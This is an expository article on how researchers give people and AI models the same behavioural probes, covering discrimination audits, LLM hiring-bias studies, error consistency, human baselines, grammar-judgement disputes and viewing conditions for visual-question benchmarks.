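# Testing people and AI systems with the same behavioural probes

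## What it means to give people and models the same test

Researchers can compare people with AI systems by treating both as something that takes an input and returns an answer. They show the same photograph, sentence or job application to a group of people and to a model, record the answers, and run one analysis on both sets. The method doesn't depend on what happens inside the brain or the neural network. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the term "decision maker" for anything, living or artificial, that turns inputs into outputs by some rule. Their analysis works the same way for two people, two models, or a person and a model.

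A probe is an input, or a controlled change to an input, that a researcher uses to see how a respondent's answer changes. The protocol is the set of test conditions: instructions, practice, time, tools, answer format and scoring. People and models can get the same probe under different protocols. In the image experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks had learned 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers had to pool all the dog breeds into "dog", for example, before comparing the networks with people. Details like these determine how much of a measured difference comes from the respondents and how much from the test.

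### From paired applicants to paired prompts

The method is much older than AI models. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic organisations in the United States worked with researchers to document racial discrimination, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) recount in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*. Turner and James (2015) describe the housing version in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*. Two testers, matched on income and housing needs but differing in race, approached the same landlord or agent about the same type of home, and each separately recorded how the agent treated them. If the agent offered one tester more homes, race was the only readily apparent difference that could explain it. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran the first national study of this kind, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

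No two live testers match perfectly, and because they know what the study is for, they may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by using fictitious résumés instead of people. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and assigned the names at random. They took the names from birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the records, because many people did not read them that way. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African American-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap of 3.20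 percentage points comes from the name.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later repeated the exercise in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

By then other researchers had applied the method to software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for names that sounded Black. Course slides from Penn HCI, *AI Auditing*, place this result at the start of the shift to software. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes research methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. One method uses "sock puppets", programs that pose as users and differ only in the feature under study, much as the résumés did. Another recruits real users to share records of what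 a platform showed them, but researchers then lose experimental control. Vecchione and colleagues point out that "audit" now refers to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that only observe. The comparisons discussed here are audits in the older, experimental sense.

The most literal application of the employers' test to language models is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026). They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for the name, and asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 to decide, "yes" or "no", whether a candidate should get a phone screening for a real job posting. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap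 exceeds the human one, but their human figure is a within-employer gap of 1.6 points, which they attribute to Kline's team. That team's own abstract gives 2.1 points, which would make the model's gap about the same as the employers'.

Even that comparison is looser than it seems, because the two gaps have the same definition but come from different protocols. The employers received applications for real job openings and did not know they were in an experiment. The models received one profile at a time as structured data, with no rival candidates and no limit on how many they could advance.

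### Four measurements

Accuracy is the share of items a respondent gets right. A person who answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy can be measured only when items have an agreed correct answer, such as which animal a photograph shows. Hiring decisions usually don't have one.

The bias effect is the change in how often an answer is given when one feature that ought to be irrelevant changes and everything else stays fixed, so it can be measured without a correct answer. GPT-3.5-turbo said "yes" to only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 443, and it gave both candidates the same answer in the rest. The bias effect is therefore 510 pairs (953 − 443) out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

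Changing only one feature is hard. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched résumés and asked for a salary estimate. Average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in every combination of model and assigned role. But the male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as in name, honorific and pronouns. For example, a man was a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". When the team separated these effects, the name, honorific and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where their effect was detectable, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. It is debatable whether a phrase like "technical lead" is irrelevant to salary.

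The answer format also affects measured bias. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured female candidates when the answer was yes or no, while the models in the salary study gave men the higher figure. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two related results. Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, found that different cues for the same group produced bias estimates that varied in size and even in direction. Vohra and Ravikiran found that switching between rating and ranking applicants had effects comparable in size to those of the demographic cues. A measured bias is therefore specific to the cue and question used, and results for people and a model are comparable only if both were given the same cue and the same question.

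Self-consistency is how often one respondent gives the same answer when asked the same thing again. If an annotator labels 50 comments, labels them again a month later, and matches the earlier label on 45, their self-consistency is 0.90. It doesn't measure accuracy, since a respondent who always gives the same wrong answer scores a perfect 1.

An employer who calls back one application in ten at random, without reading any, does not discriminate. If the applications come in pairs, one with a White-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name, only the White-named applicant gets a call in 9% of pairs, and only the Black-named applicant does in another 9%. Counting only the pairs that favour the White-named applicant would wrongly suggest discrimination in 9% of cases. Housing researchers call that count the gross measure. The net measure subtracts the pairs that favour the Black-named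 applicant, and here it gives zero.

Turner and James report a direct check on this from the national housing study of 2000. In a small number of tests, three testers visited the same agent, two of them of the same race. Any difference in how the agent treated those two had to come from something other than race, such as another customer taking the flat between visits. Such differences seemed to explain most, if not all, of the cases in which a minority tester did better than a white one.

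Models, like people, need to be checked for whether their answers change when a question is repeated. Gao and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to zero and treated each answer as fixed. Keita and colleagues note that identical requests can return different outputs, so they repeated a small set of prompts to measure how much the answers varied. Repeating a question is easier with a model than with a person, who may remember the first answer.

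Error consistency is how far two respondents fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Two respondents can each score 80% and have no mistake in common. Geirhos and colleagues measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both respondents are right on an item or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p1 and p2 and their errors fall independently, then

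expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

If a person gets 80 of 100 items right and a model gets 90, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, assuming their errors are independent. Two accurate respondents will agree on most items whatever else they have in common, so the formula removes this expected agreement. If 7 of the model's 10 errors fall among the person's 20, the two agree on 84 items, 10 more than expected.

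| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 77 | 3 |
| Person wrong | 13 | 7 |

Observed agreement is (77 + 7) / 100, or 0.84. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.38. Chance alone would have produced 2 shared errors and a kappa of 0.

Kappa is 1 when errors overlap completely, but this pair could never reach that value. Even if all 10 of the model's errors fell among the person's 20, the person would still have 10 errors that the model did not make. Observed agreement would be at most 0.90, and kappa at most about 0.62. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa cannot be high for two respondents whose accuracies differ a lot. If exactly one of them makes no errors, kappa is 0, and if both make no errors, it is undefined. When the accuracies are equal, a kappa of 0.4 can be read as the second respondent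 copying 40% of the first one's answers and working out the rest independently.

Kappa is also noisy. In the example, each extra shared error raises it by almost 0.08. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and they advise using at least 1,000, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. As Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, easy tests are also a poor choice because respondents who hardly ever fail leave few errors to compare.

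A kappa between a person and a model should be compared with the kappa between two people. Geirhos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.331 between people, and 0.068 between people and a standard image network of the time, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Some of that difference could have come from the formula, since people tend to be closer in accuracy to one another than to networks. Klein and colleagues put confidence intervals on a related set of image results and found that the gap between people and machines remained clear, but many of the differences between models did not. Xu and colleagues tested a range of models on the same image data, including some trained on both pictures and text, and none came near the level of agreement between people.

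### Which person, and how many answers

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test that a model also takes. "Human performance" can mean one person's score, the average score of several people, the score of their majority vote, or the score of the best expert among them. These scores can differ from each other by more than the gap between the people and the model.

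Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time, and the vote of five such people is right 94.2% of the time. A model with 85% accuracy beats each person individually but loses to any three of them voting together. If instead they all fail on the same 20% of questions, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than one person. The accuracy of a majority baseline therefore depends on the error consistency among the people in it.

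The best expert's score is an unreliable baseline when researchers pick that expert after seeing the scores. If ten people with the same true ability of 80% each answer 100 questions, their scores will usually differ by several points through luck, and the top score will be around 86. It is fairer to choose the expert on one set of questions and measure the baseline on another.

An average can hide differences between individual employers. Kline's team found no significant difference, on average, in how often employers contacted male and female applicants. But the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 1.92 points in favour of men looks clearly different from the average employer's, but it would be unremarkable for an individual firm. The largest gap that Gao and colleagues report,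 5.80 points in favour of women for Claude 3 Haiku, is about two standard deviations from the average and would be unusual even for an individual firm. The relevant comparison depends on how the model is used. A single model that screens applicants for many companies applies the same firm-sized bias at all of them, whereas the biases of separate firms partly cancel out.

Pooling people's answers before measuring error consistency removes individual slips and leaves only the items that most people find hard. Geirhos and colleagues instead compare the model with each person separately, item by item, and then average the kappas. Essay scores need a further step, because a low mark can come from a strict grader or a weak essay. Many-facet Rasch measurement is the standard tool for separating the two.

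The same choice arises with models. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each yes-or-no question in a set correctly. One sample per question gives an expected score of 70%, and a majority vote over five samples gives 84%. Counting a question as solved when any of the five samples is right gives 99.8%. But if a model always gets the same 70% of the questions right and the other 30% wrong, more samples change nothing. Both models have the same single-sample accuracy, so telling them apart requires measuring self-consistency. Comparing a model's majority vote over five samples with one person's single answer is like comparing a committee with an individual. Readers can notice this only if researchers report how they sampled both sides, which is part of the case for reporting standards for human baselines.

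### What answers alone cannot show

The computer programs Quicksort and Mergesort sort any list into the same order, but by different steps. Geirhos and colleagues use this example to argue that matching outputs, or matching errors, do not establish that people and networks use the same procedure. They treat similar errors as a necessary condition for similar strategies, so that zero error consistency (a kappa of zero) would rule out a shared strategy. This is a little too strong, because two people who answer every question by tossing a coin use the same strategy and have a kappa of around zero. Xu and colleagues' data show something similar, with agreement between people falling sharply on pictures so distorted that everyone is close to guessing. Low error consistency is evidence of different strategies only where the respondents do clearly better than chance.

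Wrong answers are similarly ambiguous because competence and performance can differ. A respondent may lack the ability being tested, or may have it but have trouble with the instructions or the answer format.

Paired probes detect only differences in treatment. If an employer applies the same rule to everybody and it happens to disadvantage one group, the bias effect is zero because both members of the pair are treated alike. The National Academies' *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (2002) describes this limit for housing, and the résumé experiments contain a plausible example. Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned addresses at random, and applicants from richer, whiter and better-educated neighbourhoods got more callbacks whatever their names. A preference for such addresses would disadvantage any group that mostly lives elsewhere, and a test that changed only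 the name would miss it.

A probe also measures only one step in a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback.

Researchers disagree about how much behavioural evidence can show about an AI system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think of. A system may pass a statistical test for non-discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the outputs on those cases. They want auditors to see a model's weights and internal activity, and records of how the developer built it. Cen and Alur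 (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, accept that input-output testing has gaps and cannot, for instance, reveal what the developers intended. They still regard it as the minimum for any audit, because the evidence is definitely about the system itself and the same test works on any system, however it is built.

Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument when the goal is to certify that one model is safe or fair. Comparing a model with people is different, because researchers can't inspect an employer's mind the way they can inspect a model's weights. Answers to the same probes are the only kind of evidence that a person and a model can both give in the same form.

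## Grammar tests given to people and language models

Changing the test protocol can reverse the ranking of people and a language model. In an unusually clear case from grammar research, one researcher changed only what the model saw before each test sentence. On the hardest sentences, the model went from doing far worse than the human participants to doing clearly better.

### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous", one clause sits inside another, a structure linguists call centre embedding. The inner verb, "interrupts", has to agree with "boy", although the nouns on either side of "boy" are plural.

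Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people on sentences like this in 2021 and language models in 2022. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could show it the sentence up to "daughters" and check whether "interrupts" or "interrupt" got the higher probability. When the inner noun was singular and the other two were plural, the models did worse than chance. Models seemed to handle nesting less reliably than people.

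Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out how different the two protocols were. The people had instructions, 40 practice trials at the start of each session, and feedback after every answer, while the models had only the beginning of the sentence. The people also knew they were in an experiment and that someone wanted correct answers. Half a sentence gives no such signal to a model that has learned to continue any text from the internet, including careless forum posts.

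Lampinen put two or eight correct sentences in front of each test item. One two-sentence prompt was "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." The examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test items, and none had the hardest combination of singular and plural. The model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The table gives the share of errors on the inner verb, with the nouns in the order outer, inner, distractor (actors, boy, daughters in the example).

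| | Plural, plural, plural | Singular, singular, plural | Plural, singular, singular | Plural, singular, plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, no examples | 0% | 72.0% | 40.8% | 91.8% |
| Chinchilla, two examples | 0% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 19.2% |
| Chinchilla, eight examples | 0% | 8.0% | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| People, first encounter after practice | 10.9% | 32.7% | 61.8% | 53.7% |

The human figures come from Lampinen's reanalysis of the 2021 data and cover only the first time each of 55 people met an error of that type after practice. People may have improved later, but with so few participants the trend was inconclusive (p = 0.063). Lampinen reports that even over the whole test, people's error rate in the hardest condition was higher than Chinchilla's 38.7% on more deeply nested sentences. In the hardest condition, the model made far more errors than people when given no examples, but many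 fewer when given two.

The examples seem to have worked mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect, since eight sentences with no nesting also brought its errors well below the human rate. Written instructions, the obvious way to prepare a person, hardly helped. Chinchilla did about as badly when told it was taking part in a language comprehension study as with no prompt. Giving people and the model the same instructions would have made the protocols look equal without helping both equally. Preparation matters in other human tests too. Essay graders calibrate on sample essays, and scores on visual questions depend on the viewing conditions.

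Chinchilla was probably not repeating sentences from its training data. Lampinen searched its web training text and found none of the test sentences. A broader search for the same pattern with any vocabulary found 181 matches, and most of the 50 that Lampinen read began "The fact that". Lampinen also found that adding two more plural phrases just before the verb raised the error rate from 15.8% to 19.5%, while adding another layer of nesting raised it to 38.7%. The extra phrases should have raised the error rate more if Chinchilla simply matched the verb to nearby nouns, so this is some evidence that it was following the structure of the sentence.

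Lampinen acknowledges that two differences remained. The people read Italian and the model read English. The people also had to notice a wrong verb somewhere in a sentence, while the model's score came from a choice between two forms of one verb. The second difference could matter a good deal, because a person who tends to accept sentences will miss many errors, even if they would pick the right verb when offered both. The human error rates therefore reflect both knowledge of grammar and a readiness to accept sentences. Lampinen's results undermine the claim that models are worse than people at nested sentences, but they don't show how much better Chinchilla was.

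### The same questions for 400 people and seven models

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, used much more similar protocols for people and models. They wrote 40 short questions with common verbs and no pronouns. In one item, respondents read that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and answered whether Mary deceived Lucy. Neither the people nor the models got practice or examples. Each respondent saw each question three times, so the team could measure self-consistency as well as accuracy. In one setting answers could be any length, and in the other the question ended with a request for a single word.

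The 400 people, all native speakers of English, gave 24,000 answers. The seven models, which the team tested between December 2023 and February 2024, gave 1,680. (The paper puts the total at 26,680, but these counts add up to 25,680.)

As a group, the models did no better than chance. The best of them, ChatGPT-4, got 83% right, and Llama 2 and Falcon got 66% each. The coefficients of the team's statistical model can be converted into percentages for a typical respondent on a typical question:

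| | Answers of any length | One-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 96% | about 95% |
| Models | about 44% | about 69% |

The models also answered less consistently than the people. Bard gave the same answer all three times on 66% of questions, the lowest share of any model, and Falcon did so on 83%, the highest. Gemini was among the more consistent models, but often because it repeated a wrong answer.

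Asking for one-word answers raised the models' scores by about 25 points but barely changed people's. Some of the models' gain may come from the scoring. In the one-word setting, the coders counted only the first relevant part of a reply and ignored any contradiction that followed, whereas in the open setting a later mistake could cause a reply that began correctly to be marked wrong. Even with one-word answers, the models scored about 26 points lower than people.

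Dentella and colleagues also argue that the best model is worse than the best people, because 51 people had perfect scores and ChatGPT-4 did not. This argument is weak because the top scorer in any large group is an unreliable baseline. It is also unnecessary, since ChatGPT-4 scored well below the typical person.

### Verdicts and probabilities

The comprehension questions were partly a response to criticism of an earlier study (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), which asked 80 people and three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024) summarises the results. People were more accurate than the models, especially at rejecting ungrammatical sentences. The models tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence, and often changed their answers when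 asked again. Two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, were right 59% and 56% of the time.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the question tests more than grammar, because a model must also know what "grammatically correct" means to answer it. Many people speak a language well without being able to explain its rules, and a model might likewise have learned the patterns of English without being able to say whether a sentence follows them.

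They measured probabilities instead. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

Each test sentence has a partner that differs only in the grammatical feature being tested, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Linguists call this a minimal pair. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared this measure with asking the model for a yes or no answer.

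On sentence pairs, the same GPT-3 models had perfect or near-perfect scores for every construction except centre embedding. People also had trouble with centre embedding, and only 47.1% of their judgements were correct. The lower the probability a model assigned to a sentence relative to its partner, the fewer people called that sentence grammatical (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models).

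Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. The original study marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. The study also marked some sentences wrong because they used "themselves" for one person. Many speakers do this, so people can lose points on such items for speaking a slightly different variety of English.

Finally, they gave the models the exact prompt that people had seen, which asked for the letter C or N. The two GPT-3 versions stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people. Of all the comparisons in the dispute, this one matches the human and model protocols most closely. Given the doubts about the answer key, part of the newer models' lead may come only from agreeing with the researchers' labels more often than ordinary speakers did.

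Leivada and colleagues' main objection to this reply is that it applies a double standard. Researchers can't measure the probability a person assigns to a sentence, so the comparison is between a person's judgement of one sentence and a model's preference between two. If probability reflects grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They found that the best possible cut-off sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2, 58% for davinci3, and between 55% and 61% for 13 other models.

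Leivada and colleagues also checked the raw answers to the shared prompt. Hu's team had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C", and had dropped a reply that contained neither answer letter. When Leivada's team marked all such replies wrong, people were again more accurate than the two GPT-3 versions. Leivada's team accepts that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the older models, but notes that the test sentences were online by then and that people had discussed them on social media.

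The missing cut-off looks damaging, but Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show that one should expect it even from a model that has learned the grammar. Their argument starts from how sentences come about. A writer has a message, and usually expresses it correctly but occasionally makes an error. Call the probability of the message P(m), the chance of an error ε, and the number of different errors possible at that point K. Then, for a correct sentence and a version with one error:

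P(correct) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(faulty) ≈ P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K

Dividing the probability of the correct sentence by that of the incorrect one gives K/ε, where ε is the error rate and K is the number of forms an error can take. The probability of the message cancels out, which is why a minimal pair isolates grammar. If errors occur 1% of the time and can take 10 forms, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the incorrect one.

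If the correct and faulty sentences are not a matched pair, differences in how common their messages are do not cancel out. Suppose a grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, but the correct sentence expresses a message 10,000 times rarer than that of an unrelated faulty sentence. The faulty sentence is then ten times as probable, even if the model has learned the rule perfectly. GPT-2, for instance, gives the faulty "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

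In tests on GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and compared grammatical with ungrammatical ones regardless of meaning, the grammatical sentence scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The difference is modest but in the direction the theory predicts.

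This answers the argument from the cut-off but not the complaint that people and models took different tests. Leivada and colleagues also hold that grammaticality has no degrees, and that asking which of two sentences is better is therefore the wrong question. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, replies that even if every sentence is either grammatical or ungrammatical, the strength of a model's preference between two near-identical sentences can still carry information about what it has learned.

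### What makes a comparison fair

The underlying question in the dispute is what a failure shows. Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Fluent English speakers get lost in long sentences because their memory is limited, but nobody concludes that they don't know English.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that machines should be tested with the same care that psychologists take with infants and animals. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float, so they expect things to fall. They drop their toys anyway, probably because their motor control is poor. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when limits of this kind don't decide the result.

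Researchers can get closer to that in three ways. They can give the machine human limits, for instance by blurring its images as the eye does. They can give people the machine's limits, for instance by making them choose from a fixed list of labels, as image classifiers must. People tested this way tend to agree with classifiers that label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". Or researchers can give each side a different task that suits it, as long as both tasks measure the same ability. Lampinen's example sentences and Hu's probabilities are attempts to do this.

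Firestone argues that some differences remain after every reasonable adjustment to a test, so not every failure can be excused by blaming the test. For example, chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which made it much harder to attribute the failure to his vocal tract.

By this standard, the gap on nested sentences was superficial, since two example sentences removed it. The gap in the comprehension study is better evidence of a real weakness in the models of 2023. The task didn't require judgments about grammar, and the models still did worse than people when they could answer in one word. But nobody gave the models examples. The people got none either, so both groups were tested under the same conditions. The comparison may still not have been species-fair, because an adult who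 signs up for a study already knows what a comprehension question is for.

Researchers can also easily get the human side of a comparison wrong. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Buckner deliberately leaves language aside, but nested sentences are a good example. After 40 practice trials, people still missed more than half of the wrong verbs when they first encountered the hardest type of sentence, though one might expect a native speaker to notice such errors.

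The charge doesn't work against the scores in the comprehension study, because Dentella and colleagues measured what people actually do, but it has more force against their interpretation. They attribute human mistakes to processing limits and different readings of a sentence, and say that people can work out difficult sentences on reflection, but they take the models' mistakes as evidence that models don't understand language. Their explanation of the human mistakes may well be right, but it needs a separate test, and the models should get a chance to reflect too.

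Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain more precisely how a test can hide an ability. An auxiliary factor is something other than the ability being measured that lowers the score. It may be an extra task demand, too little computation before the answer, or interference between processes inside the network. An extra demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being measured. They cite Lampinen's study and Hu's reply as cases in which a test hid what models could do.

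Lampinen's case clearly qualifies, since knowing that a text is supposed to be correct is separate from knowing which verb agrees with "boy". Hu's case is harder because the two sides disagree about what the ability is. Leivada and colleagues see the original claim as being about judging sentences, so for them, removing the judgement removes the thing they were testing. Hu and colleagues want to know what a model has learned about English, and they treat giving verdicts as a separate skill. Both measurements are sound for their own question. The verdicts are relevant to someone who wants a model to proofread, and the probabilities to someone who wants to know whether a learner can pick up grammar from text alone.

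In the comprehension study, models did worse when they could write as much as they liked, which gives little support to the idea that they need more computation. Millière and Rathkopf compare writing out intermediate steps to giving a student pen and paper, so longer answers should have helped. The scoring rules may partly explain the result.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a machine's success because the machine reached it in a way that people don't. Leivada and colleagues are wary of the opposite mistake. A right answer doesn't prove that a model has a human-like ability, just as a broken clock may show the right time. These positions are compatible, because further tests can help show whether a model's success was a coincidence. Chinchilla passed roughly that kind of test when it still chose the right verb 61% of the time on sentences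 with an extra layer of nesting. This is evidence that its method generalises, though imperfectly, whether or not the method is human-like.

The objection about double standards also applies to Lampinen's study, because Chinchilla was scored on probabilities and people on spotting errors. It barely applies to the comprehension study, where the coders were lenient towards the models and the models still scored lower than people. A simple way to meet most of the objection would be to show people both sentences of a minimal pair and ask them to choose one. People and models would then be compared on the same choice, and a habit of saying "yes" could not affect either result.

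### Newer models

All of these model scores are now out of date. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and the comprehension results are for chatbots as they were in late 2023 and early 2024. Results changed between models even within the dispute, where GPT-3 scored near chance and GPT-4 scored higher than people with the same prompt.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* introduced CenterBench, a later test of similar sentences, in October 2025. It has 360 nested sentences and 9,720 questions about their meaning. The sentences range from one inner clause, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", to six levels of nesting. Each plausible sentence has an implausible counterpart with the same structure, so a model that guesses from what usually happens will do well on the plausible sentence and badly on the implausible one. Lakretz's sentences ruled out such guesses by using people for every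 noun.

Six models all lost accuracy as the nesting deepened, and the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences widened. Models that reason step by step before answering did better, but their written reasoning still sometimes favoured the plausible reading over the one the grammar required. The pattern reversed on questions about causes, where the models did worse on plausible sentences.

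Some models of 2025 still had trouble with deeply nested sentences, but that alone doesn't distinguish them from people. Writers rarely nest clauses several levels deep, and speakers almost never do. Lakretz's participants struggled with much simpler sentences, and most people would probably need pen and paper to work out a sentence with six levels.

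## Visual questions answered under four viewing conditions

Whether a model beats people on visual questions can depend on how the people view the test, whereas in the grammar tests it depended on how the model was prepared. A visual question pairs a picture with a question about it, such as what colour a car is or which of two captions fits. Developers use large sets of these questions to evaluate vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, and often compare a model's score with a single figure for human accuracy.

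In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that figure depends on viewing conditions. They gave 960 questions, 96 from each of ten benchmarks, to 20 models and to people under four conditions.

### A glimpse or a long look

People saw each picture either for as long as they wanted or for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short for an eye movement. The question appeared either both before and after the picture or only after it. A patch of visual noise followed every picture to stop people from processing the lingering image.

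| Condition | Time with the picture | Question first appears | People's accuracy | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the picture | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before the picture | 68.7% | 13 of 20 |
| Free viewing | no limit | after the picture | 75.8% | 7 of 20 |
| Guided search | no limit | before the picture | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and a wrong one drawn at random from the benchmark's own options, so guessing would score 50% in every condition. The accuracies in the table come from 100 people who took the test online and answered 240 questions each. Every question got four to nine answers in each condition. Another 20 people took the test in a laboratory, and 33 answered some of the questions with the original options, for a total of 153 people and 35,136 answers.

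When people could look for as long as they wanted, knowing the question beforehand raised accuracy by 5.2 points. After a glimpse it added only 1.8 points, presumably because people had no time to look for anything. The gap between a glimpse and guided search ranged from 6.7 points on the benchmark SugarCrepe to 24.4 on RealWorldQA. Guessing makes these gaps look smaller than they are. If people who don't know an answer pick at random, an accuracy of 66.9% means they knew about 34% of the answers, and 81.0% means they knew about 62%.

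Of the 20 models, 13 beat people who only glimpsed the picture, and six beat people who knew the question and took their time. Both comparisons used the same models and questions. The counts would differ for another choice of models. The 20 here range from CLIP, which dates from 2021, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 93.5%.

The number of answer options can also change how people and models rank. On 192 questions from the four benchmarks with more than two options, people in guided search scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the full set, which averaged about four. Most of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing as before, people knew about 47% of the answers with two options and 44% with the full set. The score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, fell much more. It was 8 points ahead of people with two options and more than 6 points behind them with the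 full set.

### Human scores without a protocol

Readers of a benchmark paper usually can't tell which of these conditions its human score resembles. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduce visual-question benchmarks, using a language model to find relevant passages and verifying every entry themselves. They found no human baseline in 52. Of the 49 papers with a baseline, 28 don't give the number of participants, only one gives a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution. Of the 47 numerical scores, 40 are above 70%. Kang's team notes that the original experiments may have been careful, but the papers don't include enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

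Three of the ten benchmarks in the study came with a published human score, which Kang and colleagues set beside their own.

| Benchmark | Published | Glimpse | Cued glimpse | Free viewing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| V* | 98.95% | 48.0% | 47.8% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

On V*, which tests whether a model can find small details in large pictures, people scored close to chance in every condition except guided search. A model that scored 80% would be far below the published human score but far above the new one.

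The published and new scores aren't fully comparable, because the published scores cover each whole benchmark in its original format, while the new ones cover 96 sampled questions with two options each. These differences can't explain why the new score on V* is lower, since having only two options makes a question easier. The difference in scoring can't explain the lower score on MMVP either, because the published score is stricter and counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right. If errors were independent, the published score would correspond to about 98% on single questions.

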